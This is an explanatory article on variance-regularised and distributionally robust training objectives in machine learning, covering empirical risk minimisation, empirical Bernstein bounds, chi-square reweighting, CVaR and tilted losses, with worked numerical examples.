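# Variance-regularised and distributionally robust training objectives: what they optimise and why they are hard to train

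## The average loss and a penalty on its spread

A variance-regularised training objective penalises both the average size of a machine-learning model's errors and how unevenly they fall across the data. A closely related approach, the distributionally robust objective, evaluates the model under the least favourable reweighting of the data within some limit. Researchers in statistics, finance and machine learning developed both as alternatives to the plain average, which most models are trained to minimise. The average is sensible for most purposes and unusually convenient to compute, and much of the difficulty with the alternatives comes from losing that convenience.

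### Training on an average

Training starts with a sample of n examples, such as labelled photographs, and a model with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A loss function gives each prediction a number that measures how wrong it is. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) gives the two most common loss functions. The squared loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. This loss is 0 when that probability is 100 percent, about 1 when it is 37 percent, and about 6 when it is 0.25 percent.

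What anyone wants from a model is a small loss on examples it has not met. The population risk, R(θ), is the expected loss on new data from the distribution that produced the training sample. Nobody knows that distribution, so nobody can compute R(θ) directly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the sample in its place and chooses the θ that makes the average training loss smallest:

(1/n) × (ℓ(θ, X₁) + … + ℓ(θ, Xₙ))

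The two quantities can differ. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give the extreme case of a classifier that memorises every training example and guesses on everything else. Its training error is zero, but its performance on new documents could be anything. ERM is still the method used at the largest scale. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the pretraining of a language model as approximately minimising the average cross-entropy loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a massive collection of text.

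Gradient descent is the usual way to carry out the minimisation. It repeatedly moves the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the objective with respect to each parameter. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, distinguishes a local minimum, which is lowest only in its own neighbourhood, from a global minimum, which is lowest everywhere. The descent may end at either. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and every local minimum of such a function is global. An average of convex functions is convex, so the ERM objective is convex when the loss is convex in θ. The losses of deep neural networks are highly non-convex in the parameters, but gradient methods still find good approximate solutions.

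Computing the full gradient takes a pass through all n examples, which is impractical if n is in the billions and the descent needs many thousands of steps. An average loss can be minimised without this pass because its gradient is the average of the individual gradients. The gradient on one randomly chosen example therefore equals the full gradient in expectation, as does the average gradient on a minibatch, a small random sample of examples used for one training step.

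The average loss on a randomly chosen batch equals, in expectation, the average over the full dataset. Suppose a model has losses 0, 1, 1 and 6 on four examples, with an average of 2. The six possible pairs have averages 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3, 3.5 and 3.5, which also average to 2, so the errors of individual pairs cancel. The same is true of gradients. Batch gradients are still noisy, but for suitable problems, training converges to a minimum if the step size shrinks at the right rate.

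Bottou and colleagues compare how much work descent needs to come within ε of the minimum of a strongly convex objective (one that curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola). With full gradients, the work is proportional to n × log(1/ε). With single examples, it is proportional to 1/ε and does not depend on n. They also point out that if the training set consisted of ten copies of a smaller one, a full-gradient step would take ten times as much computation with no benefit, while a step on a random example would take the same amount as before. Real data are not exact copies, but large collections are redundant enough for the argument to apply. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) points out that if every step uses a fresh example, the random gradient equals the gradient of the population risk on average, so the method directly minimises the population risk even though nobody can compute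 it.

### What the average leaves out

The model with losses 0, 1, 1 and 6 has an average loss of 2, and so does a second model with losses 2, 2, 2 and 2, so ERM ranks them equally. If these are cross-entropy losses, the second model assigns the right answer a probability of about 13.5 percent on every example, which is mediocre but never disastrous. The first assigns it 100 percent on one example, about 37 percent on two, and only about 0.25 percent on the fourth.

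The two models differ in loss variance, which is the average squared distance of one model's losses from their mean. The first model's losses differ from their mean by −2, −1, −1 and 4, so the variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 16)/4 = 5.5 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2.345. The second model's variance and standard deviation are both zero.

The 6 is easy to notice among four examples, but the average can hide it among a million. If a rare kind of case makes up one percent of the data and the loss on it climbs from 1 to 3, the overall average rises by only 0.02, which an improvement of about 0.02 on each of the common cases would offset. Holland (2023) makes the general point in *Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling* that minimising expected loss targets good average performance and guarantees nothing about the spread of the losses, the worst examples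 or the differences between subpopulations.

An obvious remedy is to add a variance penalty, a term that grows with the variance or the standard deviation of the losses:

average loss + c × standard deviation of the losses

The user chooses the number c. With c = 0, this is ERM. With c = √2, about 1.414, the steady model scores 2 and the uneven one scores 2 + 1.414 × 2.345 = 5.317. Holland traces the idea of penalising spread to Harry Markowitz's work on choosing investment portfolios, which traded expected return against variance. Machine learning came to the idea differently, and the difference affects how large c should be.

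### A bound that contains the variance

Hoeffding's inequality, which learning theorists use more often than any other such inequality, bounds how far an average can be from its expectation. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the population risk exceeds the average loss by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a sample of n examples. This allowance is the same for every model, however much its losses vary. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, complain that this leaves a "uniformly blurred view" of the candidates. The average loss is a much better estimate of the risk when the losses vary little, so a good bound should be tighter for models with low variance.

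Bennett's inequality, which is also classical, does reflect it, but it contains the true variance of the loss, and that is as unknown as the population risk. Maurer and Pontil put the variance computed from the sample in its place and paid for the substitution with slightly larger constants. Their empirical Bernstein bound, again for independent losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed model, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

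R ≤ average loss + √(2 V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

V is the sample variance, for which they divide by n − 1 and not by n. (For the four losses that gives 7.33 in place of 5.5; with a large sample the difference is negligible.)

Training picks one model out of many after looking at the data, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. For a finite list of N candidates it is enough to replace 2/δ by 2N/δ. For infinite families of limited complexity Maurer and Pontil prove a version with larger constants. All the versions share one shape:

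R(θ) ≤ average loss + C₁ √(loss variance / n) + C₂ / n, for every θ

The population risk is at most the average loss, plus a constant times √(variance/n), plus a remainder of order 1/n.

The empirical Bernstein bound can be tighter than Hoeffding's when a model's losses have low variance. With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's allowance is 0.039 for any model. For a model whose losses have variance 0.01, the empirical Bernstein allowance is 0.017, half from the variance term and half from the remainder. For a model with the largest possible variance, about 0.25, it is 0.052, which is worse than Hoeffding's. At 100,000 examples the remainder is very small, and the low-variance model's allowance is roughly a quarter of Hoeffding's.

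The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) still presents the bound in its 2009 form and records only one improvement, which changes n − 1 to n in the last term. A more serious restriction is that the bound assumes independent data, while much real data comes in sequences. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) extends the approach to one class of dependent data, processes that start afresh from time to time.

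### Sample variance penalisation

If the right-hand side of a bound is an upper limit on the population risk, one may as well choose the model that makes it smallest. That is how Maurer and Pontil arrived at sample variance penalisation, which selects the model with the lowest value of

average loss + λ √(V / n)

where λ is zero or more and λ = 0 gives back ERM.

A variance penalty favours the steadier of two models with the same average loss. This is useful because training selects the lowest average among many models, and the selected model tends to be one whose average loss on the sample understates its true risk. When the sample does understate a model's risk, it does so by more if the model's losses vary widely. For a single model chosen in advance, high variance would not be a reason for rejection, since its average loss is as likely to overstate its true risk as to understate it.

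Maurer and Pontil give an example with two models. One has a loss of exactly 0.5 on every example. The other has a loss of either 0 or 1, with an expectation slightly above 0.5, so it is the worse choice. If that expectation is 0.55 and the sample has 100 examples, the second model's average loss falls below 0.5 in about 13 percent of samples, and ERM then picks it. With λ = 2.5, the second model carries a penalty of about 0.12 and is chosen in fewer than one sample in a thousand. Excess risk is how much worse the chosen model is than the best available. Maurer and Pontil prove more generally that, in this setting, the excess risk of ERM cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, while the excess risk with a suitable penalty shrinks at the rate 1/n.

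The example is built to favour the penalised rule, and Maurer and Pontil call it "a very artificial construction". If the coin's expectation is instead 0.45, the coin is the better model, and ERM picks it in about 82 percent of samples of 100, while the penalised rule picks it in about 7 percent. Maurer and Pontil concede that their method does worse than ERM when the better models have the larger variances. A model that does very well on common cases and badly on rare ones has both a low average loss and a high variance, so this seems a natural situation, though they call it "a somewhat unnatural situation".

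They also ran a simulation with 500 candidate models in each trial. Each model had two equally likely losses, with their mean drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75 and their standard deviation between 0 and 0.25. Over 10,000 trials at each sample size, from 10 to 500 examples, the penalised choice with λ = 2.5 had lower excess risk than ERM. The advantage was consistent, but they describe it as small compared with the risk of the best models, about 0.25. They had not tried the method on real data.

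The penalty is there because high variance makes the average loss an unreliable estimate. More data makes the estimate more reliable, so the penalty shrinks as the sample grows. With λ = 2.5, the coefficient on the standard deviation is about 0.8 for ten examples, 0.11 for 500 and 0.025 for 10,000. The name "variance regularisation" also covers using the penalty to guard against rare, bad failures. That motive does not weaken with more data, so someone with this aim would hold the coefficient fixed, at 1.414 for example, but the theorem does not justify doing so at large n.

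### Two defects of the raw penalty

The first problem with the penalty is that it can make the objective non-convex even when the loss is convex. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) shows this with a small example. The data are the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all equally likely. The model is a single guess θ, and its loss on the number X is |θ − X|. The average loss is convex, and its only minimum is at θ = 0.

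Unlike the average loss, the standard deviation is not convex in θ, because it has a bump in the middle. At θ = 0 the losses are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their standard deviation is 0.748, but at θ = 0.25 and θ = −0.25 it is only 0.707. Beyond 2 in either direction the curve is flat at 1.414, because moving θ further out adds the same amount to all five losses. Adding the average loss does not remove the bump if the coefficient c on the standard deviation is large. With c = 1.414, the whole objective is 2.258 at θ = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2.240 near both θ = 0.145 and θ = −0.145.

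A poor local minimum is easy to see on a plot when the model has one parameter, but with thousands of parameters a descent may stop in one and give no sign of it. Maurer and Pontil end their paper by calling an efficient implementation perhaps the most pressing open problem, because the penalised objective is often non-convex where ERM is convex. *Empirical Bernstein Boosting* (Shivaswamy and Jebara, 2010) offers a partial solution for boosting, which builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time. Duchi and Namkoong object that this solution applies only to classification-like problems and does not guarantee a global minimum.

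Losing convexity matters less for a deep network, because ERM is already non-convex there. The second defect affects every kind of model.

The penalised objective can improve when the model gets worse. For the earlier losses of 0, 1, 1 and 6, with c = √2, the objective is 5.317. If the loss of 0 rises to 1 and the others stay the same, the average rises from 2 to 2.25. But the losses are now closer together, so the standard deviation drops from 2.345 to 2.165 and the objective falls to 5.312. If that loss rises only to 0.5, the objective is even lower, at 5.302. A training procedure that minimises this objective can therefore favour a change that makes one example worse and improves none.

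The slope of the objective shows where this comes from. Raising one loss z by a small amount changes the objective by that amount, divided by n, times the weight

1 + c × (z − mean) / (standard deviation)

The weights on the four losses are −0.21, 0.40, 0.40 and 3.41, whereas under ERM each would be 1. The penalty is meant to put a large weight on the loss of 6, but as a side effect it puts a negative weight on the loss of 0, so descent will increase that loss whenever possible. With c = 1.414, any example whose loss is more than 0.71 standard deviations below the mean has a negative weight, and most data sets will contain many such examples.

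Maurer and Pontil's shrinking coefficient makes the problem much milder. With λ = 2.5 and 500 examples, a loss would have to lie about nine standard deviations below the mean before its weight turned negative, which will hardly ever happen. Negative weights remain possible in principle whenever λ is above 1, as it always is in their bound. The problem is therefore worst when the coefficient is large enough to have much effect on rare failures, which is why many people want the penalty.

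Researchers in finance met the same problem earlier. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, describe monotonicity, the requirement that a position which loses at least as much as another in every possible outcome must not get a lower risk score. Scores that combine a mean with a measure of spread do not meet this requirement in general, and the standard example is mean-variance analysis in Markowitz's style. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, adds that variance treats good and bad surprises alike. Losses of 0, 5, 5 and 6 have the same variance as losses of 0, 1, 1 and 6, namely 5.5, although the outlier in the first set is the one example that the model gets right.

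Both defects arise because the objective can fall when an example's loss rises. The average plus a multiple of the standard deviation is a convex function of the losses. A convex function of convex losses is guaranteed to be convex in the model's parameters if it never decreases when a loss rises, but this one sometimes does. Duchi and Namkoong's five numbers show the problem. As θ moves from 0 towards 0.145, two of the outer losses grow and two shrink by the same amount, so the average rises only because of the middle example, which the model fits exactly at θ = 0. The weight on that example at θ = 0 is −1.27, so the objective falls as θ moves away from it. Duchi and Namkoong's replacement for the penalty allows no negative weights, and it is convex whenever the loss is.

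## From a variance penalty to a worst-case reweighting of the data

Duchi and Namkoong replace the variance-penalised objective with the highest average loss a model could have if the training examples were weighted unequally, with a limit on how unequal the weights can be. Minimising a worst case of this kind is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The version used here, in which the worst case is taken over distributions close to the observed data, dates from about 2013.

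If the limit on the weights is tight enough, the worst-case weighted loss exactly equals the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses.

### The adversary's problem

A hypothetical adversary sees a model's losses z₁, …, zₙ on the n training examples and chooses a weight for each example to make the weighted average of the losses as large as possible. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1.

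ERM gives each of the n examples weight 1/n. Relative weights, written w, are n times the actual weights and are easier to work with. An example with relative weight 1 counts as much as it does under ERM, and one with relative weight 2 counts twice as much. The relative weights always average 1.

Without a limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the worst example. The chi-square divergence measures how far the weights have moved from equality:

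chi-square divergence = ½ × average of (wᵢ − 1)²

The radius r is the largest divergence the adversary may use. The uncertainty set contains every weighting within that radius, and the robust objective is the largest weighted average loss in the set. A radius of 0.1 is just enough to delete a sixth of the examples and spread their weight evenly over the rest, and a radius of 1 is enough to delete two thirds.

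### Deriving the identity

The weighted average loss is the average of wᵢzᵢ. The differences wᵢ − 1 sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every loss does not affect how much the reweighting adds. Subtracting the mean loss gives

weighted average = mean + average of (wᵢ − 1)(zᵢ − mean)

The second term is an average of products. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of wᵢ − 1 is at most √(2r), because half its square is the divergence. The root-mean-square of zᵢ − mean is the standard deviation of the losses. Therefore

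weighted average ≤ mean + √(2r × variance)

The adversary reaches this ceiling only by using the whole radius and making wᵢ − 1 proportional to zᵢ − mean, which leaves one choice:

wᵢ = 1 + √(2r) × (zᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

An example with an average loss keeps its weight. An example's weight rises by √(2r) if its loss is one standard deviation above the mean, and falls by the same amount if its loss is one standard deviation below. The slope of the penalised objective in the previous section gave the same weights, with c = √(2r). A penalty coefficient of 1.414 therefore corresponds to a radius of 1.

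The formula can ask for negative weights, which the rules forbid. If none of the weights it gives is negative, the adversary can use them, and the identity is exact:

robust objective = mean + √(2r × variance)

*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) restates the identity under the same condition. It also covers the optimistic counterpart, which uses the most favourable weights. The plus sign then becomes a minus, so the objective rewards variance.

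### Four losses, five radii

The losses 0, 1, 1 and 6 have mean 2 and variance 5.5. For each of five radii, the table shows the worst-case relative weights, the robust objective, and the value of the formula.

| Radius r | Weight on 0 | Weight on each 1 | Weight on 6 | Robust objective | Mean + √(2r × variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.619 | 0.809 | 1.763 | 3.049 | 3.049 |
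| 0.6875 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.279 | 3.442 | 5.302 | 5.317 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6.062 |

At r = 0.1 the worst example counts for 1.763 times its usual share, and the other three count for less. The identity stays exact up to r = 0.6875, where the weight on the loss of 0 reaches zero. At r = 1 the formula would give that example −0.206 times its usual share. The adversary can't use negative weights, so it sets this one to zero (clipping), and the worst case is slightly below the formula. From r = 1.5 onwards all the weight is on the loss of 6, so the robust objective stays at 6. The formula keeps rising above 6, which no weighted average of the losses with non-negative weights can exceed.

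Once clipping starts, each weight is proportional to the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold, and losses below the threshold get zero weight. At r = 1 the threshold is 0.558. The same rule appears in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), for a variant that penalises the adversary for divergence instead of imposing a fixed radius.

Staib, Wilder and Jegelka (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization*, worked out the value in the clipped case. They treat problems where larger values are better, such as choosing facility locations to cover demand, so their signs are the reverse of those here. Translated to losses, if m of the n examples keep a positive weight, the worst case is

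mean of the m losses + √(a × variance of the m losses), with a = (1 + 2r)m/n − 1

With r = 1, the three examples that keep their weight have losses 1, 1 and 6, with mean 2.667 and variance 5.556, and a is 1.25. The result is 5.302, as in the table. So the worst case is still a mean plus a multiple of a standard deviation, but both are computed without the examples that have the lowest losses.

### Why clipping repairs the penalty

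Raising the loss of 0 to 1 lowered the penalised objective from 5.317 to 5.312, but it raises the robust objective at r = 1 from 5.302 to 5.312. (With losses 1, 1, 1 and 6 no weight needs clipping, so the two objectives agree at 5.312.)

The repair works for any set of losses because the weights are non-negative. Raising one loss therefore cannot lower any of the weighted averages available to the adversary, including the largest. It may leave the largest unchanged, though. As the first loss rises from 0 to 0.558, the robust objective stays at 5.302 because that example has zero weight. Descent on this objective will not raise the loss on an easy example to reduce the objective, as it might under the raw penalty, but it will not act to keep that loss low either while the example has zero weight.

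We can also understand clipping by supposing that we may raise any of the four losses, but not lower any, to make the penalised objective as small as possible. The best choice is to raise the loss of 0 to 0.558 and leave the others unchanged. This reduces the penalised objective from 5.317 to 5.302, which is the value of the robust objective. In general, the robust objective is the largest function of the losses that never exceeds the penalised objective and never decreases when a loss increases.

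A closely related construction appears in finance. In *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009) replaced the usual trade-off between mean and variance with what they describe as its best monotone approximation. The two agree wherever the original is monotone, meaning that it does not rank a higher payoff below a lower one. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) writes these preferences as a worst case over reweightings, with a penalty proportional to the average squared relative weight minus 1, which is twice the chi-square divergence.

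### Why the robust objective is convex

If the loss on each example is convex in the model's parameters θ, the robust objective is convex too. For any fixed set of weights, the weighted average of the losses is convex because the weights are non-negative. The robust objective at each θ is the largest of these weighted averages, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

To see why the last step holds, consider two parameter settings and the point halfway between them. Under the weights that are worst for the halfway point, the weighted loss there is at most the average of the weighted losses at the two ends. Other weights may give a higher loss at each end, so the robust objective there is at least as large. The robust objective at the halfway point is therefore at most the average of its values at the ends, and the same argument works for any other point between them.

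The mean plus √(2r) standard deviations is also a maximum of weighted averages, but over a larger set that includes negative weights. Multiplying a convex function by a negative weight makes it concave, so some of these weighted averages may not be convex, and the argument no longer shows that their maximum is convex.

Duchi and Namkoong's example of a single guess θ for the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 shows the difference. With c = 1.414, the penalised objective has a bump between two minima near θ = ±0.145. The matching robust objective, with r = 1, is 2 at θ = 0 and 2.065 at θ = ±0.145. It has no bump, and its minimum is at 0, where the average loss is also lowest.

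However, the two objectives are no longer close. At θ = 0 the penalised objective is 2.258, well above the robust objective's value of 2, because the adversary puts all the weight on the two outer numbers and clips the other three weights to zero. If the loss is convex and no weight needs clipping anywhere in a region, the penalised objective equals the robust one there and is therefore convex too. So wherever the penalised objective is non-convex, some weights must be clipped, and the robust objective cannot both match the penalised one exactly and remove its non-convexity.

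With a convex loss, a worst-case expectation is much more tractable than a variance penalty. Kuhn and colleagues point out that even simple mean-variance problems with convex losses are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently. A worst-case expectation of a convex loss is still convex, whatever the uncertainty set. Deep networks have non-convex losses anyway, so for them the only benefit that remains is removing the variance penalty's perverse incentive.

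### How close the two objectives are

Duchi and Namkoong bound the gap for losses that lie in an interval of length M. Write s for the standard deviation of the losses in the sample. Their first theorem is

max(√(2r) × s − 2Mr, 0) ≤ robust objective − mean ≤ √(2r) × s

The upper bound follows from the same Cauchy-Schwarz step as before. It doesn't require the losses to lie in a bounded interval, and Kuhn and colleagues prove it for any loss with a finite expected size. For the lower bound, no loss lies more than M below the mean, so if s is at least √(2r) × M, no weight turns negative, no clipping occurs and the identity is exact. If s is smaller, the penalty √(2r) × s is less than 2Mr, and the lower bound is zero.

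Either way, the robust objective falls short of the formula by at most 2Mr. As r shrinks, the penalty falls in proportion to √r and the maximum shortfall in proportion to r, so the shortfall hardly matters at small radii unless the variance is tiny. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives an asymptotic version of this result for other smooth divergences, which are all approximately quadratic when the relative weights are close to 1.

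The theorem can be very loose. For the four losses at r = 0.1, M is 6 and √(2r) × s is 1.049, so the lower bound is zero although the identity is exact. Staib and colleagues state a sharper condition, which for losses becomes

variance ≥ 2r × (mean − smallest loss)²

For the four losses this gives r ≤ 0.6875, the value in the table. The condition depends on how far the smallest loss lies below the mean. A large maximum loss makes the condition easier to meet because it raises the variance.

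The identity therefore holds over a wide range of radii when failures are rare. If a model has a loss of 1 on one percent of examples and 0 on the rest, the mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0099. The identity is then exact for every radius up to 49.5, at which point the failures carry all the weight. At r = 0.1, each failure has a relative weight of about 5.4, while each success drops only to 0.96. If the model instead fails on 99 percent of examples, the identity breaks down at a radius of about 0.005, because the few successes lie so far below the mean that their weight reaches zero there.

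A user can check the condition on any sample, but proving a theorem about training requires showing in advance that the condition will probably hold. In the conference version of their paper, Duchi and Namkoong set r = ρ/n, with ρ chosen by the user, and draw the examples independently from a distribution under which the loss has variance σ². The identity is exact with probability at least 1 − exp(−nσ²/(36M²)), provided that n is at least M² times the largest of 24ρ/σ², 16/σ² and 1. For losses between 0 and 1 with variance 0.01, and ρ = 3, n must be at least 7,200. The guaranteed probability is about 86 percent at that size and above 99 percent with 20,000 examples. The journal version prints a condition without ρ, which cannot be right for large ρ, and a step in the proof there uses n ≥ 44ρM²/σ².

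Training compares many models, so the identity should hold for all of them simultaneously. Duchi and Namkoong prove that it does for all models in a family that have a loss variance of at least 32ρM²/n, with a probability that falls as the family gets richer. With ρ = 3, M = 1 and 20,000 examples, this threshold is 0.0048. Clipping may occur for models with less variance, but the shortfall is at most 2Mr, or 0.0003.

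### Three traps in the notation

Duchi and Namkoong write the radius r as ρ/n, so their penalty is √(2ρ × variance / n). Maurer and Pontil's penalty has the same form, with λ = √(2ρ), except for a small difference in whether the variance is divided by n or n − 1. Maurer and Pontil's λ = 2.5 therefore corresponds to ρ = 3.125, which gives r = 0.00625 with 500 examples. If ρ is held fixed, the radius shrinks as data accumulate, as Maurer and Pontil's penalty does. Fixing r instead fixes the coefficient on the standard deviation.

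Some copies of the text end the square-root sign too early and show √(2ρ/n) × variance. The variance belongs under the root, because doubling every loss must double the robust objective, but it quadruples the variance.

Kuhn and colleagues define the chi-square divergence without the factor of one half used here, so their coefficient on the standard deviation is √r rather than √(2r). A radius of 0.1 here corresponds to 0.2 in their convention.

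### The gradient

When the worst weights are unique, the gradient of the robust objective is a weighted average of the gradients on the individual examples:

(1/n) × (w₁ × gradient on X₁ + … + wₙ × gradient on Xₙ)

The w's are the worst-case relative weights at the current θ. They change with θ, but this contributes nothing to the gradient because the weights already maximise the weighted loss, so a small shift within the uncertainty set can't increase it to first order. ERM uses the same expression with every w equal to 1.

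Among the four examples, the one with loss 6 has a quarter of the total weight in an ERM step. In a robust step, it has 44 percent at r = 0.1 and 86 percent at r = 1. At r = 1, the example with loss 0 has no influence on the step.

The weights depend on how the losses compare with one another, not on their absolute size. If a model has losses 2, 2, 2 and 2.001, the adversary at r = 0.1 still uses the whole radius and gives the last example a relative weight of 1.775. Equal weights give an average loss of 2.00025 and the adversary's weights give 2.00044, so the values are nearly the same even though the gradients may differ greatly. Staib and colleagues therefore insist on solving the adversary's problem exactly when they differentiate the objective. If all four losses are exactly 2, every weighting gives the same value, so the worst weights are not unique and the robust objective can have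 a kink.

The robust objective weights each example according to all n losses, whereas ERM fixes the weights before training starts. With a radius of 0.1, if the loss of 6 falls to 2, the relative weight on each loss of 1 rises from 0.809 to 1 and the weight on the loss of 0 drops from 0.619 to 0.368, even though the losses on those three examples have not changed.

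## Other worst-case objectives and what each one optimises

Replacing the adversary's chi-square constraint with a different rule changes the objective. The losses 0, 1, 1 and 6, with mean 2 and variance 5.5, illustrate most of the differences.

### A price on reweighting

With a chi-square penalty, the adversary may choose any weights, but it pays a price λ for each unit of divergence:

penalised objective = largest value of (weighted average loss − λ × chi-square divergence)

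Write each relative weight as 1 + h. Apart from the mean, an example with loss z then contributes h × (z − mean) − λh²/2, which is largest at h = (z − mean)/λ. These values of h average to zero, as they must. Putting them back in gives

mean + variance / (2λ)

provided that no weight is negative, which requires λ to be at least the mean minus the smallest loss. At λ = 5 the weights are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.8, and the objective is 2 + 5.5/10 = 2.55. Clipping starts when λ drops below 2.

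So a penalty yields the variance, while a constraint yields the standard deviation. Doubling all four losses doubles the constrained objective but more than doubles the penalised one, from 2.55 to 6.2, so a good λ for one loss function may be a bad one for another. The two adversaries also behave differently when the losses are nearly equal, as with the earlier losses of 2, 2, 2 and 2.001. The penalty with λ = 5 gives the last example a relative weight of 1.00015, practically the same as in ERM, whereas the constraint gives it 1.775.

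Kuhn and colleagues prove a formula that connects the constraint and the penalty. With the factor of one half used here, √(2r × variance) is the smallest value of λr + variance/(2λ) over all positive λ. For the four losses and r = 0.1, the best λ is 5.24. Each term is then 0.524, and adding both to the mean gives 3.049, the same as the earlier constrained value. A constraint therefore acts like a penalty whose coefficient λ adjusts to the model. The best λ is the standard deviation of the losses divided by √(2r), so reweighting is penalised less as the losses even out.

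### The average of the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples. For the four losses, it is 6 at α = 0.25 and 3.5, the average of 1 and 6, at α = 0.5. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* writes CVaR as an adversary's problem in which no relative weight may exceed 1/α. The adversary gives the worst examples this maximum weight until the weight runs out. At α = 0.4 the maximum is 2.5, so the loss of 6 gets 2.5, the losses of 1 share the remaining 1.5, and the objective is 4.125.

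CVaR also has a dual form, a minimisation that reaches the same value as the adversary's maximisation:

CVaR = smallest value over η of: η + (1/α) × average of max(z − η, 0)

For any threshold η and any allowed weights w, the weighted average loss is η plus the average of w × (z − η). Losses below η can only reduce that average, and no weight on the others exceeds 1/α, so the right-hand side is never less than the worst-case loss. The two are equal when η separates the worst fraction α of losses from the rest. At α = 0.5, η = 1 gives 1 + 2 × 1.25 = 3.5, while η = 0 and η = 2 both give 4. The dual replaces a ranking of the whole data set with one extra scalar parameter, η, and an ordinary average.

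CVaR is not a variance penalty, even when α is close to 1. As long as the adversary takes weight only from the easiest example, the value is

mean + (1/α − 1) × (mean − smallest loss)

At α = 0.9, the CVaR is 2.222, and the loss of 6 has the same relative weight as each loss of 1, namely 1.111. A CVaR objective with α close to 1 gives less weight to the easiest cases and weights all the others equally, so it does little to single out a rare failure. A small α does single it out, but it also ignores most of the data at each step.

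CVaR is easier to interpret than a divergence limit. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the whole. Nobody has to specify that subpopulation in advance. They acknowledge that relating a subpopulation's size to the radius of a general divergence is hard.

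### Exponential tilting

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of w × ln w. If the adversary pays a price of 1/t for each unit of it, the objective becomes

(1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × loss))

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed this objective as a general alternative to ERM, with t as the "tilt". *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies the objective's population version with the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson had already used in 1972.

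The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(t × loss). With t = 0.5, they are 0.164 on the loss of 0, 0.270 on each loss of 1 and 3.295 on the loss of 6, and the objective is 3.615. The objective approaches the plain average as t approaches 0 and the largest loss as t grows. Unlike CVaR or a clipped chi-square objective, it never reduces an example's weight to zero, though the weight can be small.

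For small t, a Taylor expansion gives approximately

mean + (t/2) × variance

This expansion is the chi-square penalty with λ = 1/t. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) loosely describes the second term as t times the variance, but the coefficient is t/2. The expansion becomes less accurate as t grows. At t = 0.1 it gives 2.275, and the exact value is 2.296. At t = 0.5 it gives 3.375, and the exact value is 3.615. At t = 2 it gives 7.5, which is more than the largest loss, and the exact value is 5.307.

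Li and colleagues also allow negative t, which makes the reweighting favourable by giving smaller losses more weight. At t = −0.5 the objective for the four losses is 1.139, and the loss of 6 has little effect. This is sensible if the 6 comes from a wrong label but harmful if it comes from a rare, genuine case. We can't distinguish these cases from the loss alone, so the choice of sign for t depends on what we believe about the data.

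### Why smooth divergences agree at small radii

The KL and chi-square divergences belong to a large family. Each member assigns a cost φ(w) to a relative weight w and averages the costs over the examples. The cost is zero at w = 1. Its slope there can also be zero without loss of generality, because adding a multiple of w − 1 to the cost does not change its average. If φ is smooth, its Taylor expansion near 1 therefore starts with the quadratic term:

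φ(w) ≈ ½ × φ″(1) × (w − 1)²

Here φ″(1) is the curvature of the cost at 1. Up to this factor, the quadratic term is the chi-square cost. When r is small the adversary can only afford weights near 1, so the robust objective is approximately

mean + √(2r × variance / φ″(1))

Kuhn and colleagues prove this for bounded losses, with an error that shrinks faster than √r. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) gives a corresponding expansion for random samples. The curvature is 1 for both KL and the chi-square divergence defined with a factor of one half, so their radii are directly comparable.

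The argument fails for the total variation distance, half the average of |w − 1|, because |w − 1| has a kink at w = 1. When the radius r is small, the adversary moves a fraction r of the total weight from the smallest loss to the largest, which adds r × (largest loss − smallest loss) to the average loss. The table shows the robust objective for the four losses under each kind of constraint.

| Radius r | Mean + √(2r × variance) | Chi-square | KL | Total variation |
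|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.332 | 2.332 | 2.339 | 2.06 |
| 0.1 | 3.049 | 3.049 | 3.112 | 2.6 |
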